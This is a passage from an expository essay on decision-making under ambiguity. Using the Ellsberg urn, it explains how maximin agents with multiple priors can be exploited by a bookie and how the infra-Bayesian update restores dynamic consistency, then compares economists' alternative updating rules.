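A bookie can take advantage of this. He gives Ingrid a red-or-yellow ticket, then offers to exchange it for black-or-yellow for 10 cents. This doubles her guarantee, so she pays. After the draw, he tells her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, either ticket would have paid $1, and she has lost 10 cents. If it isn't, she pays another 10 cents to swap black for red, and ends up with what her first ticket would have given her, minus 20 cents. Either way, she is worse off than if she had never traded. Unlike Omega, this bookie never knows more than she does when she trades.

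Ingrid could protect herself by foreseeing that she will change her mind, but she would then pay to avoid information. If she holds black-or-yellow and knows that she will pay 10 cents to swap on hearing "not yellow", she is guaranteed about 23 cents instead of 67, so she would pay up to 43 cents not to hear anything about the ball. Elga raises this as a remaining difficulty for maximin, in the same errata where he clears it of the charge about his two bets.

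This can happen even if she isn't completely ignorant. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives an example equivalent to an urn of 120 balls, with 40 red and between 30 and 50 black. After she learns "not yellow", a bet on red is worth at least 40/90 and a bet on black at least 30/70. Red's lead of less than two cents is enough to reverse her plan.

Kosoy explained on AXRP that the best plan under maximin often hedges across possible outcomes so that none is too bad. Updating each distribution separately discards the outcomes that didn't happen, so the hedge no longer makes sense. In the urn, bets on black and yellow hedge each other because any distribution with few black balls has many yellow ones. Once Ingrid ignores yellow, betting on black looks too risky.

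### The infra-Bayesian update

Kosoy and Appel solve this by recording the branches that didn't happen. Ingrid's hypothesis becomes a set of pairs instead of a set of distributions. Each pair consists of a distribution that need not sum to 1 and a constant that she adds to its expected value. She updates on "not yellow" as follows.

1. She removes yellow from each distribution without rescaling what is left. The distribution with black at x now has red at 1/3 and black at x. These sum to 1/3 + x, the probability it gave to what she observed.
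2. She adds a constant equal to what her plan expected to earn in the excluded branch. Her ticket paid $1 on yellow, which had probability 2/3 − x, so the constant is 2/3 − x.
3. She finds the worst case of each option over all the pairs:
   - keeping black is worth x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3, whatever x is;
   - swapping to red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − x) = 1 − x, which could be as low as 1/3.

Ingrid keeps her ticket, so the bookie gets nothing from the second swap. Without the constant, red would be worth 1/3 and black 0, and she would swap as before.

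A further step shifts and rescales all the values so that a payoff of 0 in the remaining branch is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 is worth 1. In this urn, those payoffs already have those values. In the urn with 30 to 50 black balls, black is then worth 5/9 and red 4/9. The order of the options stays the same.

The general rule, which Aryal and colleagues write out for their agent, takes the same steps. Let L be what the agent observed and g what its plan pays. After the update, an option f is worth, before rescaling,

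min over P of [ P's expected payoff from f where L holds + P's expected payoff from g where L fails ].

Before any observation, this is also the worst case of the plan "do f if L happens and otherwise stick to g". The updated agent therefore ranks its options as it ranked the corresponding plans at the start, so if its plan was best then, it is still best now. When the set contains only one distribution, the constant is the same for every option and doesn't affect the ranking, so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

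The same update works for Kosoy's repeated counterfactual mugging, with its prize of 1 and payment of 0.1. Suppose the coin has landed heads and Ingrid must decide whether to pay. If she updates each distribution separately, paying is worth −0.1 in the worst case and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses. With the infra-Bayesian update, she adds what she expected from tails, which is 0.5 if Murphy guessed that she would pay and 0 if it guessed that she would refuse. Paying is then worth at least 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, while refusing still has a worst case of 0, so she pays as planned.

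The update is fairly easy to carry out if the set has few corners. Aryal and colleagues point out that the update never creates new corners, so their agent only has to update the ones it already stores.

### What the update depends on

The constant is measured in utility, so Ingrid can't update without knowing what she wants and what she would have done in the branches that didn't happen. Bob's updated probabilities depend only on his prior and the observation. Two infra-Bayesian agents with the same prior and the same evidence can end up with different hypotheses because they had different stakes in the yellow balls.

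This can look odd, because Ingrid's choice depends on what her ticket would have paid on a yellow ball, even though she knows the ball isn't yellow. Suppose she had started with a ticket on black alone. After "not yellow" the constant is zero, so she values red at 1/3 and black at 0, and she swaps. If she had started with black-or-yellow, she would keep her ticket. In both cases she knows the same things about the urn, and her ticket will pay $1 on black and nothing on red.

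Elga objects to this kind of dependence in his 2010 paper, in reply to the suggestion that agents with imprecise probabilities should make plans and stick to them. His example is Sally, who cares only about money. Her plan requires her to take bet B if she has already refused bet A, but she may refuse B if it is the only bet she was ever offered. The money at stake in B is the same either way, so Elga sees no reason for her to treat the two cases differently. He finds a bare rule against breaking plans implausible.

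Ingrid can answer that she has a reason to stick to her plan, because it guarantees her 2/3. If she were disposed to break it, she would never have had that guarantee, and a bookie could charge her for changing her mind. Predictors give her a further reason, since they respond to what she would do in branches that may never occur. These reasons won't persuade someone who thinks only the remaining consequences matter. Economists call that principle *consequentialism* (philosophers use the word for a view in ethics), and the infra-Bayesian update violates it.

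Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, explain that agents who dislike unknown probabilities generally have to give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism. They asked people to choose before and after a signal in a variant of Ellsberg's urn. Most of those who didn't mind unknown probabilities followed both principles and behaved like Bayesians, while most of those who disliked them violated at least one. Hill (2020) argues that the usual formal statement of dynamic consistency is mistaken and that a better one removes the conflict.

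### The economists' answers

Economists faced this problem well before infra-Bayesianism. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) keeps dynamic consistency and ordinary updating of each distribution, but restricts which sets of distributions an agent may have. The set must be *rectangular*, meaning that any probabilities it allows for the first piece of news can be combined with any probabilities it allows for what comes after.

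Ellsberg's urn isn't rectangular when the news is whether the ball is yellow. The chance of "not yellow" and the chance of red given "not yellow" can each be anything from 1/3 to 1, but the two must multiply to 1/3. A rectangular set has to allow every combination, so the overall chance of red could be anything from 1/9 to 1. Ingrid would have to discard the one thing she knew for certain, that a third of the balls are red. Black-or-yellow would then guarantee nothing and red-or-yellow would guarantee 1/3, so she would be consistent only because she would choose red-or-yellow, the worse plan, from the start and never want to swap.

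Rectangular sets make more sense when the uncertainties are separate, for example when an adversary can choose freely at each step regardless of what happened before. They lose information when a fact links the branches, as the number of red balls does here.

Hanany and Klibanoff let the agent keep its original set and its Ellsberg preferences. After the news, it applies Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, selected according to its plan and the options available. In their urn, updating every distribution puts the probability of red between 4/9 and 4/7. If yellow would have paid nothing, the agent uses only the distributions that give red a probability of at least 1/2 after updating, so it still prefers red. If yellow would have paid $1, it uses those that give red at most 1/2, and is content to stay with black.

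The agent could satisfy both requirements here by always settling on a probability of exactly 1/2. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out as a general solution by adding a third option that pays 19/36 of a dollar whether the ball is red or black. To stick to its plan, the agent must now assign red a probability of at least 19/36 in the first case and at most 17/36 in the second, and no single probability can satisfy both. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) later provided practical algorithms for such updates.

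Their agent depends on its earlier plan just as Ingrid does, but the drawback is different. It ends up with an ordinary set of probabilities only by dropping distributions that the evidence did not rule out. Ingrid keeps all of her distributions, but for each one she has to remember a constant that records what she would have earned if the ball had been yellow.
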